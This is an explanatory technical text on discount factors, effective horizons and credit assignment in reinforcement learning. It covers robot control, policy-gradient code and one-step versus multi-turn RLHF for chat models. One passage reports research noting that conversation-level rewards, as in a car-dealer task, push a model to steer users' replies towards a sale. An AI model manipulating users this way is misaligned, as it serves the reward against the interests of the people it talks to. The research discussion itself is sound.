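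The designers of TD-MPC2 wanted one set of training settings that would work across many tasks, so they replaced the fixed value with a rule. If an episode lasts T steps, the rule is

γ = (T/5 − 1)/(T/5) = 1 − 5/T, kept between 0.95 and 0.995

Since 1 − γ = 5/T, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is T/5, a fifth of the episode. The limits keep it between 20 and 200 steps, so it is exactly a fifth only for episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps. T counts the agent's decisions, so a 1,000-step simulation has T = 500 if the agent repeats each action for two steps.

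| Episode (steps) | γ from the formula | γ after the limits | Effective horizon (steps) | Share of the episode | Weight of a reward a full episode away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 20 | 40% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20 | 20% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 200 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 200 | 4% | about 10⁻¹¹ |

The 500-step row is for the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks, where the rule gives the usual discount factor of 0.99. Over most of the range, at the start of an episode, a reward at the end counts for less than 1% of its full weight. This hardly matters for walking or balancing, because the agent earns rewards throughout the episode and good movement now usually leads to good movement later.

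At each decision, TD-MPC2 simulates three steps ahead and uses a learned value estimate for everything after that. On a 500-step task, its effective horizon is more than thirty times as long as the three steps it simulates.

*XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) still used the rule, for simulated manipulation tasks such as hammering a nail or fitting a nut onto a peg. It applied the rule to its new method and to two baselines, XQC and SAC, but a third baseline, RLPD, had a fixed γ of 0.99. Both choices give the same γ for episodes of 500 steps, but for episodes of 100 steps, RLPD's effective horizon would be five times as long as that of the other methods.

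The rewards in these tasks are sparse, with none for partial progress. Here too, the discount mainly encourages speed. At γ = 0.99, success after 100 steps is worth about 2.7 times as much as success after 200, so an optimal agent would accept a higher risk of dropping the nut to finish sooner.

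## Discounts and cut-offs that help learning without defining the goal

Most game-playing and robot agents learn from discounted rewards, but researchers judge them by undiscounted ones, such as the total score in an Atari game. Engineers who set γ = 0.99 for such a game usually do so because agents trained with that value tend to score more points, not because they believe a point 100 steps away is worth only 0.37 of a point now. In much of deep reinforcement learning, γ is therefore a setting of the learning algorithm, like the learning rate. Several other cut-offs, which limit how far back an algorithm passes credit for a reward or how far ahead it simulates, are also settings of this kind.

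### Discounted training, undiscounted scores

In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with values of γ between 0.9 and 1, and scored them on total undiscounted reward. Performance peaked at about 0.99, although γ = 1 matches the score and should have done best if γ affected only the agent's goal. Agents trained with lower values gave up too much later reward, and learning became unstable at higher values.

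The loss at low γ can be large. In a small grid world from the same paper, the agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, but only −0.5 for a step in a puddle. The best route totals −6.5. With γ below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and ends up with −11.

In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test with PPO on simulated robots. PPO trains two networks, a policy (the actor) and a value estimator (the critic). The researchers tried five discount factors from 0.95 to 1 for the critic, with 30 runs per setting, and scored the agents without discounting. The best discount factor was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually lowered performance.

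### Why learning is easier with a discount

A discount limits the range of values the critic has to estimate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that range is 0 to 100 at γ = 0.99 and 0 to 10,000 at γ = 0.9999.

Discounting also limits the damage from bootstrapping, in which the algorithm updates one state's value estimate using the estimate for a later state. If the estimate for the next state is 10 points too high, the target for the present state is 10γ points too high. If every update can add a further error of up to ε, the total error can reach ε/(1−γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, errors don't shrink as they pass back to earlier states. This is a particular problem for DQN because it bootstraps from the highest action-value estimate, which is often too high.

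Discounting also reduces noise in the returns. Suppose each reward has independent random noise with a variance of 1. The undiscounted return over 1,000 steps then has a variance of 1,000, while the return at γ = 0.99 has a variance of 1/(1−γ²), or about 50.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether noise alone explained why PPO did better with γ below 1 than with γ = 1. They replaced the critic's usual target, the full return that follows each state, with a one-step target that contains much less randomness, and γ below 1 still did better. They then gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next from each state. The extra samples did little harm at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 they significantly reduced performance on four of six tasks. They infer that a critic trained at γ = 1 generalises worse to unfamiliar states, so a long horizon seems to make values harder to learn even apart from the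 noise.

A shorter horizon can also reduce overfitting. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues generated random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions and estimated a model of each from limited data. They computed the optimal policy for the estimated model at various discount factors γ, then scored it in the true MDP at γ = 0.99. On average, planning with a γ below 0.99 gave the best score, and the best γ rose with the amount of data.

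Their explanation is that γ controls how many policies the planner is choosing between. If the rewards are fixed and the transition probabilities can vary, the only policy that can be optimal at γ = 0 (barring ties) is the one that takes the largest immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, more policies become optimal for some set of transition probabilities. For γ close enough to 1, at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies can be optimal, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of 1,024. A planner with more candidates is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

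Jiang and colleagues also bounded the loss from planning with an inaccurate model and a shortened horizon. One term of the bound falls to zero as γ rises to the value used for scoring. The other grows at least as fast as the square of the effective horizon but shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so more data favours a longer horizon.

These proofs cover planning in an explicit model with few states and apply to deep networks only by analogy. Tessler and Mannor draw a similar conclusion for networks, citing a 2020 paper by Amit and colleagues. They describe the discount as a low-pass filter that removes some of the noise from learning.

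Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, found that shorter horizons can also help agents with poor sensors. They used CartPole, where the agent earns 1 point for each step it balances a pole on a moving cart, for up to 500 steps. They trained ten PPO agents at each combination of five discount factors (0 to 0.98) and three levels of sensor noise. With accurate sensors, γ = 0.98 scored highest. With moderate noise, a shorter horizon could do better, and with heavy noise no setting worked.

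### Fitting γ to the learning algorithm

If a short horizon makes learning easier and a long one makes the result better, an obvious approach is to start short and lengthen the horizon during training. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with DQN on Atari games. After every 250,000 steps, they updated γ by the rule

γ_new = 1 − 0.98(1 − γ_old)

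Each increase in γ lengthens the effective horizon by about 2%. The schedule was set so that γ reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, so it started at about 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 steps.

The table compares average scores at 20 million steps, over five runs each.

| Game | Constant γ = 0.99 | Rising γ |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 7,960 | 13,031 |
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 |
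| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 |
| Breakout | 363 | 356 |

The Seaquest average is misleading. Two of the five runs with a rising γ scored over 11,000, but the other three scored under 2,600, worse than any run with a constant γ.

Much of the benefit was faster learning. By 50 million steps, the agents with a rising γ were ahead in three of six games and slightly behind in the other three. They beat the original agents in all six only when François-Lavet and colleagues also started with a higher learning rate and lowered it as γ rose. When the researchers let γ rise past 0.99 without further precautions, scores fell sharply and the network greatly overestimated its values.

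In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) trained one network to estimate values at many discount factors at once. They wanted to imitate hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after a delay of t the weight 1/(1+kt) for some constant k. Studies have found that people and animals discount roughly this way. Hyperbolic discounting also suits an agent that faces a constant risk of termination but is unsure how large the risk is. At long delays, the weight falls more slowly than under ordinary discounting. With k = 0.01, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 9% of its weight, compared with 0.004% under ordinary discounting at γ = 0.99.

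Learning values at extra horizons can help a network even if it doesn't use those horizons to choose actions. Fedus and colleagues added these value estimates as a side task to Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN, without using hyperbolic discounting, and Atari scores often improved.

More recent experiments show how much the best γ depends on the rest of the algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control a genetic algorithm that searches for a hidden string of bits. At each step, the agent decides how many candidate strings to try, aiming to find the hidden string with as few evaluations as possible. The table gives the average number of evaluations per bit for 200-bit strings, using the best policy found at each setting. An optimal policy needs 5.61.

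| Algorithm and reward | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.9998 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN, original reward | 7.72 | 7.05 | 6.72 | 5.88 | 5.86 |
| DDQN, shifted reward | 7.12 | 5.72 | 5.81 | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| PPO, original reward | 7.89 | 7.81 | 7.61 | 7.62 | 7.65 |

DDQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation, did best without a discount when trained on the original reward. The researchers then subtracted a constant b from every reward, which encourages exploration by making untried actions look better in comparison. With this change, the best γ was 0.99. The subtraction can lower values by as much as b/(1−γ), so it has a much larger effect when γ is close to 1. At γ = 1, it also penalizes every step, which the score doesn't do, so the weaker result there may partly reflect a changed goal.

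PPO did badly at every γ, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute partly to noisy returns. In tests with 100-bit strings, the variance of the return stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 but grew steeply with episode length at γ = 1. The agents all had the same goal of minimising evaluations, but the best discount for one algorithm was a poor predictor of the best discount for another.

### The discount missing from policy-gradient code

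PPO is a policy-gradient method. Such methods run the current policy, then adjust its parameters to make actions with good results more likely. To increase the discounted return from the start of an episode, the adjustment should follow

E[Σ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

Here Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected discounted return after taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and ∇log π is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. Inside Q, the discount reduces the weight of rewards that come long after the action. The factor γᵗ in front also reduces the weight of actions that come late in the episode. At γ = 0.99, the decision at step 300 should count only 5% as much as the first.

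Most policy-gradient code omits the outer γᵗ factor, so late decisions count as much as early ones. *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) identified this problem in several popular algorithms. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a widely used library, including PPO and SAC, omitted the factor. Only one of the original papers mentioned the omission.

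There is a practical reason to omit the factor γ^t, which weights the decision at step t in the policy gradient. In a 1,000-step episode at γ = 0.99, it would give each decision in the second half less than 1% of the first decision's weight, so the agent would learn very little from half of its experience. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) notes that restoring the factor can make performance worse. But Zhang and colleagues built tasks where the reward changes sign partway through, so that late experience is a poor guide to early decisions, and the version with the factor did better on them.

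Without the factor, the update no longer follows the gradient of the discounted return, and may not follow the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas prove this with a task that has two decisions. The agent first continues with probability σ(θ₁) or stops. If it continues, it then collects 1 point with probability σ(θ₂). The usual update changes the two parameters in proportion to

F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) and F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

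If F₁ and F₂ were the partial derivatives of a single function with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, then ∂F₁/∂θ₂ would have to equal ∂F₂/∂θ₁. The first is γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and the second is σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), so they are equal only when γ = 1.

The usual update can lead to the worst possible policy. In another example from the same paper, one parameter controls the choice between actions A and B in every state. An agent that always picks A receives rewards of 1, −2 and 100, while one that always picks B receives −1, 2 and −100. A gives both the higher first reward and the higher total. At γ = 0, the correct discounted update includes only the first decision, where A is better by 2. The usual update also includes the second decision, where B's immediate reward is better by 4. Training therefore moves towards always choosing B, which gives the lowest possible return with or without a discount.

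Nota and Thomas report that similar examples exist at γ = 0.99 in longer tasks. Their proofs assume exact updates on data from the current policy, so they don't directly cover every part of PPO or SAC. Nota and Thomas consider it an open question why these algorithms often work well in practice.

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, suggests a partial answer by treating the usual update as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. His argument starts from the fact that the undiscounted return equals the discounted value of the first state plus (1−γ) times the sum of the discounted values of all later states. For example, at γ = 0.9, the discounted values along the one-parcel warehouse robot's far trip are 6.2 at the dock, 8 in the aisle and 10 at the far shelf. The formula gives 6.2 + 0.1 × (8 + 10) = 8, which is the undiscounted return.

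The usual update increases the discounted values of the states the agent visits, but does not account for how changing the policy changes which states those are. Nota proves that the resulting error is at most proportional to 1−γ. If γ rises towards 1 at a suitable rate as the learning rate falls, the undiscounted gradient goes to zero, as it would with exact gradient ascent. For tasks that never end, Thomas shows that under certain conditions, the algorithms that omit the factor γᵗ follow the gradient of average reward.

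This makes it hard to treat γ as the agent's own preference. A policy trained with PPO contains no discount factor, and its training didn't maximise the discounted return. We can't conclude from γ = 0.99 that the agent would take 1 point now over 2 points in 100 steps, although an optimal discounting agent would. But γ still affects what the agent learns, because the update for each action gives little weight to rewards far beyond the effective horizon. Training therefore does little to encourage actions whose rewards come only that late.

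γ is more closely connected to behaviour in DQN, which chooses actions by comparing their estimated discounted returns, but behaviour still depends on γ and the rewards together. Tessler and Mannor proved that for any γ above 0, the rewards can be modified so that a discounting agent ranks outcomes by their original undiscounted totals. The simplest way is to divide the reward at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the discount.

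### n-step returns and generalised advantage estimation

The credit-assignment horizon is how far back from a reward the learning algorithm can change the actions that led to it. An algorithm can wait until the episode ends and credit each action with everything that followed, but this signal is noisy. It can also look at one reward and use a value estimate for the rest, but the estimate may be wrong. An n-step return combines the two by adding up n actual rewards and then a value estimate, V:

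r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, averages over all values of n. PPO usually uses it to judge how much better an action turned out than expected. The calculation has three steps:

1. At each step k, compute the error in the value estimate, δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ). It is positive if the step went better than the estimate implied.
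2. Subtract V(s₀) from the n-step return. The intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving δ₀ + γδ₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹δₙ₋₁.
3. Average these sums over n, with weights (1−λ), (1−λ)λ, (1−λ)λ² and so on, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. The error δₖ appears in every sum with n greater than k, and the weights of those sums add up to λᵏ.

The result is

Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + … = Σ (γλ)ᵏδₖ

An error k steps after the action therefore has weight (γλ)ᵏ. The same weights appear in older algorithms that work back from each error to earlier actions, such as those that Thomas analyses. These algorithms keep a record of recent actions and multiply it by γλ at every step.

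In Stable-Baselines, PPO defaults to γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so γλ is 0.9405. The weights on successive errors add up to about 17 steps, compared with 100 for the discount alone. An error 100 steps after an action gets 0.2% of its full weight.

Changing γ changes the values that the critic is supposed to learn, whereas λ only determines how much the algorithm relies on the critic's estimates. If those estimates are exact, λ has no effect on the average update, because the estimates already account for all later rewards.

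When Nguyen and colleagues tuned PPO automatically, the search selected λ = 0.705 and γ = 0.986, which give weights that sum to only 3.3 steps. Training became more stable, but for strings of 100 bits or more, the policies were no better than those trained with the default settings.

### How value estimates extend credit

Even an algorithm that looks only one step ahead can learn about distant rewards if it visits the same states repeatedly. Suppose the warehouse robot starts with every value estimate at 0 and keeps making the far trip at γ = 0.9. After each action, it replaces its estimate for the state it was in with the reward plus 0.9 times its estimate for the next state.

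| Trips completed | Dock | Aisle | Far shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| 2 | −1.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 8 | 10 |

The prize affects the far shelf's value on the first trip, the aisle's on the second and the dock's on the third. All three values are then correct, even though each update covered only one step. With λ = 1, GAE would have credited the robot's first move with 6.2 after a single trip. Value estimates can therefore pass credit back over many steps, but this takes time and passes errors back too.

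Several other parts of a system can have short windows without making the agent short-sighted, because a value estimate covers what comes later:

| System | What the window limits | Window (steps) | Effective horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, library defaults | weights in GAE | about 17 | 100 |
| OpenAI Five, end of training | backpropagation through memory | 16 | 6,300 |
| TD-MPC2, 500-step task | simulation before each action | 3 | 100 |

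OpenAI Five's network had a memory that it updated at every step. Backpropagation through time trains such a memory by computing how its earlier contents affected later outputs. This takes a lot of computing resources over long sequences, so engineers limit how many steps back it goes. For OpenAI Five, the limit was 16 steps, or about 2 seconds, in games that lasted around 45 minutes. The memory could hold information for longer, but backpropagation couldn't directly train the network to store a fact for use ten seconds later. Credit for rewards minutes away could still reach the policy through the value estimates.

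Agents with a learned world model, such as DreamerV3, can also practise on imagined rollouts, sequences of events generated by the model. These are usually short because errors accumulate. If the model gets each step right 98% of the time, a 15-step rollout is entirely correct 74% of the time, and a 100-step rollout only 13%. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) presents a method that learns how quickly errors build up around each state and shortens rollouts where the model is unreliable. A value estimate covers what comes after the rollout, as it does in TD-MPC2's three-step simulations.

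### Time limits

Engineers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps simply to start a new one. The learning algorithm then has to treat the stop either as a true end, after which there are no more rewards, or as an interruption.

If a CartPole agent can balance the pole indefinitely and earns 1 point per step, the correct value with γ = 0.98 is 50, provided the task has no time limit. If an episode stops at step 500 and the code treats this as a true end, the target for the last state is just the final reward of 1. A state from which the pole falls on the next step has the same target, so the critic learns from contradictory data. If the code bootstraps past the cut-off instead, the target is 1 + 0.98 × 50 = 50.

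The error from treating a time-limit cut-off as a true end grows with the effective horizon. An agent that can't observe the elapsed time has to give a balanced pole the same value estimate early and late in the episode. If the code treats the cut-off as a true end, the average value over a 500-step episode is about 45 instead of 50 at γ = 0.98, and about 184 instead of 500 at γ = 0.998, where the effective horizon is as long as the episode.

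Pardo and colleagues (2018) recommend bootstrapping past the cut-off when the time limit is only a convenience, and including the remaining time in the state when the limit is part of the task. Zhang and colleagues followed the second approach in their 1,000-step robot tasks by adding the current step number to the state. This lets the critic learn that values fall towards the end, and it works at γ = 1, where balancing forever would have no finite value.

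The two approaches can produce different behaviour near the end of an episode. If the time limit is a true end and the agent can see the clock, it has no reason to avoid a fall that would happen just after the last step. If the algorithm bootstraps past the limit, training still discourages actions that would lead to such a fall. The agent's value estimates can therefore include rewards that would have come after the episode ended, even though the episode's length limits which rewards it experiences.

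## Learning from human feedback as a one-step choice

Most chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains them on people's preferences between responses. Usually, the model writes one response to a prompt, a reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The training code treats this as a true end and adds no estimate of reward that might follow.

### InstructGPT's settings

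*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three stages OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that set the pattern for later work. First, contractors wrote example responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine model responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict these rankings. The difference between two responses' scores is the predicted log odds that a person would prefer one to the other, so a response that scores 1 point higher has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred. Finally, the team used PPO to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, over 256,000 episodes and about 31,000 different prompts.

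Ouyang and colleagues call the setting for this last stage "a bandit environment". In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward, and the episode ends. Here, the situation is the prompt, which can include earlier messages. Each episode presents a random customer prompt, so the model's response doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

The paper's appendix states that "No discount is applied", which means γ = 1. (The paper also uses γ for a coefficient, set to 27.8, that weights a separate objective of predicting ordinary text.) It gives no value for λ, which controls how far PPO relies on value estimates when it assigns credit. The team followed the method of an earlier OpenAI project. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 for that project.

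With no discount, the end of the response sets the horizon. For InstructGPT, that was at most 1,000 tokens, or one turn.

### One action or many

The bandit description treats the whole response as one action. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO with each token as an action and the reward model's score given after the last token. If γ = 1 and there is no other reward, the two descriptions give the same policy gradient.

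Take a response of three tokens, y₁, y₂ and y₃, to a prompt x, with a score of R. The probability of the response is the product of the token probabilities:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂)

With the response as one action, the gradient estimate is R∇log π(y|x). With three actions, it is

G₁∇log π(y₁|x) + G₂∇log π(y₂|x, y₁) + G₃∇log π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂)

where G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the returns from each token onwards. The first two tokens earn nothing themselves, so at γ = 1 all three returns equal R. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the three terms add up to R∇log π(y|x). This holds for every sampled response, and not just on average.

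At γ = 0.9, the returns for the three tokens would be 0.81R, 0.9R and R, and the usual update would give the last token the most weight. If the code also included the outer factor γᵗ, which most policy-gradient code omits, all three tokens would get 0.81R, and the discount would only scale down the scores of longer responses. Yang and colleagues suggest this as a little-explored way to control length, but it would favour shorter responses only when scores are positive. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the contractors' own examples averaged 0, and a discount would have reduced the penalty on negative-scoring responses as they got longer.

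When the credit-assignment horizon is short, it matters a great deal whether it is measured in tokens or responses. Suppose an engineer sets the horizon to one token but still scores only the finished response. The last token then gets the whole score, and every earlier token gets a return of 0. Training would change only the model's choice of final token, which is normally the end marker, so the model would learn only when to stop. With a horizon of one response, every token in the response shares the score. A one-token horizon would make sense only if something scored the response as it was being written.

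### The penalty for drifting from the original model

InstructGPT did have another reward. At each token, the training code subtracted a penalty for drifting from the model that had learned from the contractors' examples. Write π₀ for that original model and r for the reward model's score. The full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

with β = 0.02 for InstructGPT. The log ratio for the response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so each token can carry its own part of the penalty. Suppose a three-token response scores 2, and training has doubled the probability of the first token, left the second unchanged and raised the third by half.

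| Token | Penalty at this token | Return, tokens as actions | Return, response as one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 1.978 | 1.978 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.992 | 1.978 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 1.992 | 1.978 |

The two descriptions no longer give the same update for each sample. When the whole response is treated as one action, the third token's update includes the penalty for drift at the first token, which the third token could not have affected. This adds noise but no bias, because subtracting an amount that was fixed before the model chose a token doesn't change that token's average gradient. At γ = 1, both descriptions still have the same objective.

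The penalty makes an early token's return depend on more than the final score. An opening now has a lower return if it leads to text that the original model gives a low probability. The penalty applies only within the response, so it doesn't extend the horizon past the end.

It also limits what the training can change. The policy that maximises the penalised reward is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

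At the optimum with β = 0.02, a lead of 0.1 points multiplies a response's relative odds by e⁵, or about 148. Two responses with equal scores keep their original relative odds. So if the original model picked up a tendency from human writing that doesn't affect the score, such as planning far ahead, one-step training does not push the model to lose it. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

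Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the model's outputs varied and close to those the reward model had seen in training. When they optimised too hard against an earlier reward model, people liked the summaries less, even though the predicted preference kept rising.

### Dropping the token-level machinery

If one response is one action, much of PPO may be unnecessary. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested this by removing parts of PPO. When they varied λ, the reward was highest at λ = 1, which uses the full return, and fell with each reduction to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They also removed PPO's clipping, which limits the size of each update, and training was no worse. They argue this is because a pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its gradients are much less noisy than those of an agent that starts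 from random behaviour.

Treating a whole response as one action leaves a plain policy gradient. Ahmadian and colleagues compared two versions. One assigns returns token by token and uses a learned value estimate as its baseline. The other is REINFORCE, an older algorithm that they applied to whole responses, with a running average of past rewards as the baseline. They also tested RLOO, which needs no value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. If two responses score 3 and 1, the first gets +2 and the second gets −2.

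The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 preferred to a reference response.

| Method | Action | Reddit summaries | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient | token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four samples | response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The middle two rows are the closest test of the choice of action. They differ by at most 3 points, about what one would expect from two descriptions of the same objective. PPO's result with Llama is harder to interpret. Its dialogue responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 61 for RLOO, so that run may simply have gone badly.

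Practice has since moved in this direction. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues find that methods without a value network dominate, and that nearly all methods assign credit from full returns instead of bootstrapping. GRPO, one of the most common methods without a value network, also compares several responses to the same prompt. Developers use it heavily with automatically checked answers as well as with human preferences. However, Yang and colleagues note arguments that value networks could help on longer tasks.

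### The user's next message

The one-step description leaves out what happens after the response. If a chat model gives a confusing answer and the user has to write back three times, none of those messages affects the reward. Earlier turns can appear in the prompt, but the model gets no credit for handling them well.

The reward can still reflect later consequences if the rater foresees them. A rater who reads a recipe and notices that the cake will burn can mark the recipe down without baking it, and the reward model can learn to give such recipes lower scores. But raters can't always predict consequences. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether each output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

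The discount between turns matters for clarifying questions because nearly all of their value comes later. Suppose a user asks who won last year's football final, and half of the people who ask this mean American football. A direct answer satisfies half of them. Asking which sport they mean satisfies nobody immediately, but suppose it lets the model satisfy 90% on its next turn. With a discount factor of γ per turn, the direct answer is worth 0.5 and the question is worth 0.9γ, so the question is better when γ exceeds about 0.56. Ordinary RLHF has γ = 1 between the tokens of a response but, in effect, γ = 0 between turns, which makes the question worth 0.

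Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that chat models often guess what the user meant because raters see only one turn. These raters may prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question whose benefit comes only in later turns.

One-step training doesn't rule out clarifying questions. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations listed asking for clarification as helpful behaviour if a request was too confusing. But Ouyang and colleagues also told contractors to skip inputs with a very unclear task, which probably removed many of the prompts where a question would have been most useful.

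*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scored one such case in several ways. A user wanted a function to split a text file into words using a particular software library. One response immediately supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked about the user's preferences first. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the code. Both responses scored 0 for task success, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the researchers simulated two or three further turns and scored the result, the question scored far higher.

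### Training on whole conversations

The smallest extension of a one-step choice adds one exchange. Zhang and colleagues had a simulated user answer each clarifying question, let a model reply, and preferred the questions that led to the answer the user wanted. They tested this on factual questions, many of them ambiguous, and measured overlap with the correct answers by F1 score. With Llama 3 as the base model, training on these two-turn preferences gave a score of 36.5. Using an ordinary reward model trained on single-turn preferences gave 30.9, slightly worse than the 31.5 from imitating example questions alone.

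These models asked a question every time, even when there was no ambiguity. A version that could choose between asking and answering scored 29.1, against 24.8 for a model that always answered directly.

*CollabLLM* rewards a response partly for its effect on later turns. For each candidate response, the training code simulates up to w more turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and scores the whole conversation. The score combines task success with an AI judge's rating of how interactive the model was, minus a penalty for length. Wu and colleagues tried w = 0, which counts only the immediate response, and w = 1, 2 and 3. Longer windows generally helped, and the team considered w = 2 a good balance between results and computation.

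They also had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant over at least eight turns. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. Conversations averaged 28.4 minutes, so a turn took at most about three and a half minutes on average, and a window of two further turns covers at most about seven minutes.

The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of unambiguous questions directly, down from 90%.

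*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) extends the episode to the whole conversation. The paper describes single-turn RLHF as a contextual bandit with horizon H = 1, and replaces it with an MDP in which each turn is an action and the only feedback is a preference between two finished conversations. A value function then assigns credit to the individual turns. In the main experiment, one language model taught a topic to another over about 10 turns, and Gemini Ultra judged which lessons were better in place of human raters.

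The judge preferred multi-turn RLHF to single-turn RLHF in 82% of comparisons when the model had 3 billion parameters, but in only 55% when it had 770 million. The single-turn judge was told to consider each reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, but this did not make up for rating replies before the conversation had finished.

In another baseline, Shani and colleagues continued the conversation to its end from both alternative replies before judging them, but still trained on single turns. Multi-turn RLHF won 59% of comparisons with this baseline, as scored by a smaller judge model. They suggest that judgments made this way go out of date as training changes how the model would continue the conversation. The online versions of *CollabLLM* partly avoid this problem by simulating new conversations with the current model.

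| Training | What the reward covers | Horizon (turns) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | one response | 1 |
| Two-turn preferences | a question and the reply after the user's answer | 2 |
| *CollabLLM* | a response and one to three further turns | 2 to 4 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | the finished conversation | about 10 |

Longer horizons also create an incentive for the model to influence the user. Shani and colleagues trained another model as a car dealer whose reward was the sale price. They point out that asking for too much may look like a bad reply on its own but can be part of a strategy that ends in a higher price. Under single-turn RLHF, the customer's next reply affects the dealer's reward only through what the rater imagines it will be. When the reward depends on the whole conversation, the customer's replies are part of the environment, and training favours whatever steers them towards a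 sale.

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from simulated users, and *CollabLLM*'s study with real people covered only a single writing session. None of the rewards in the table counts what happens after the conversation ends. *RLHS* (2025) partly addresses this by showing evaluators a simulated outcome of the model's advice before they rate it. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced advice that served users better than training on immediate feedback did. The effective horizon then depends on the simulation, and *RLHS* cautions that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over several stages.

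## Outcome rewards over long reasoning and agent runs

For many tasks, a program can check the result without a human rater. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, run tests on new code, or inspect a calendar after an agent has moved a meeting. Developers use such checks to train models that reason at length and work with tools. The model usually receives an outcome reward, which is a single reward at the end of the attempt, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. These attempts can contain tens of thousands of tokens or dozens of turns, unlike the single replies in RLHF.

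### One score for the whole attempt

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. The advantage of attempt i, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and mean(R) and std(R) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

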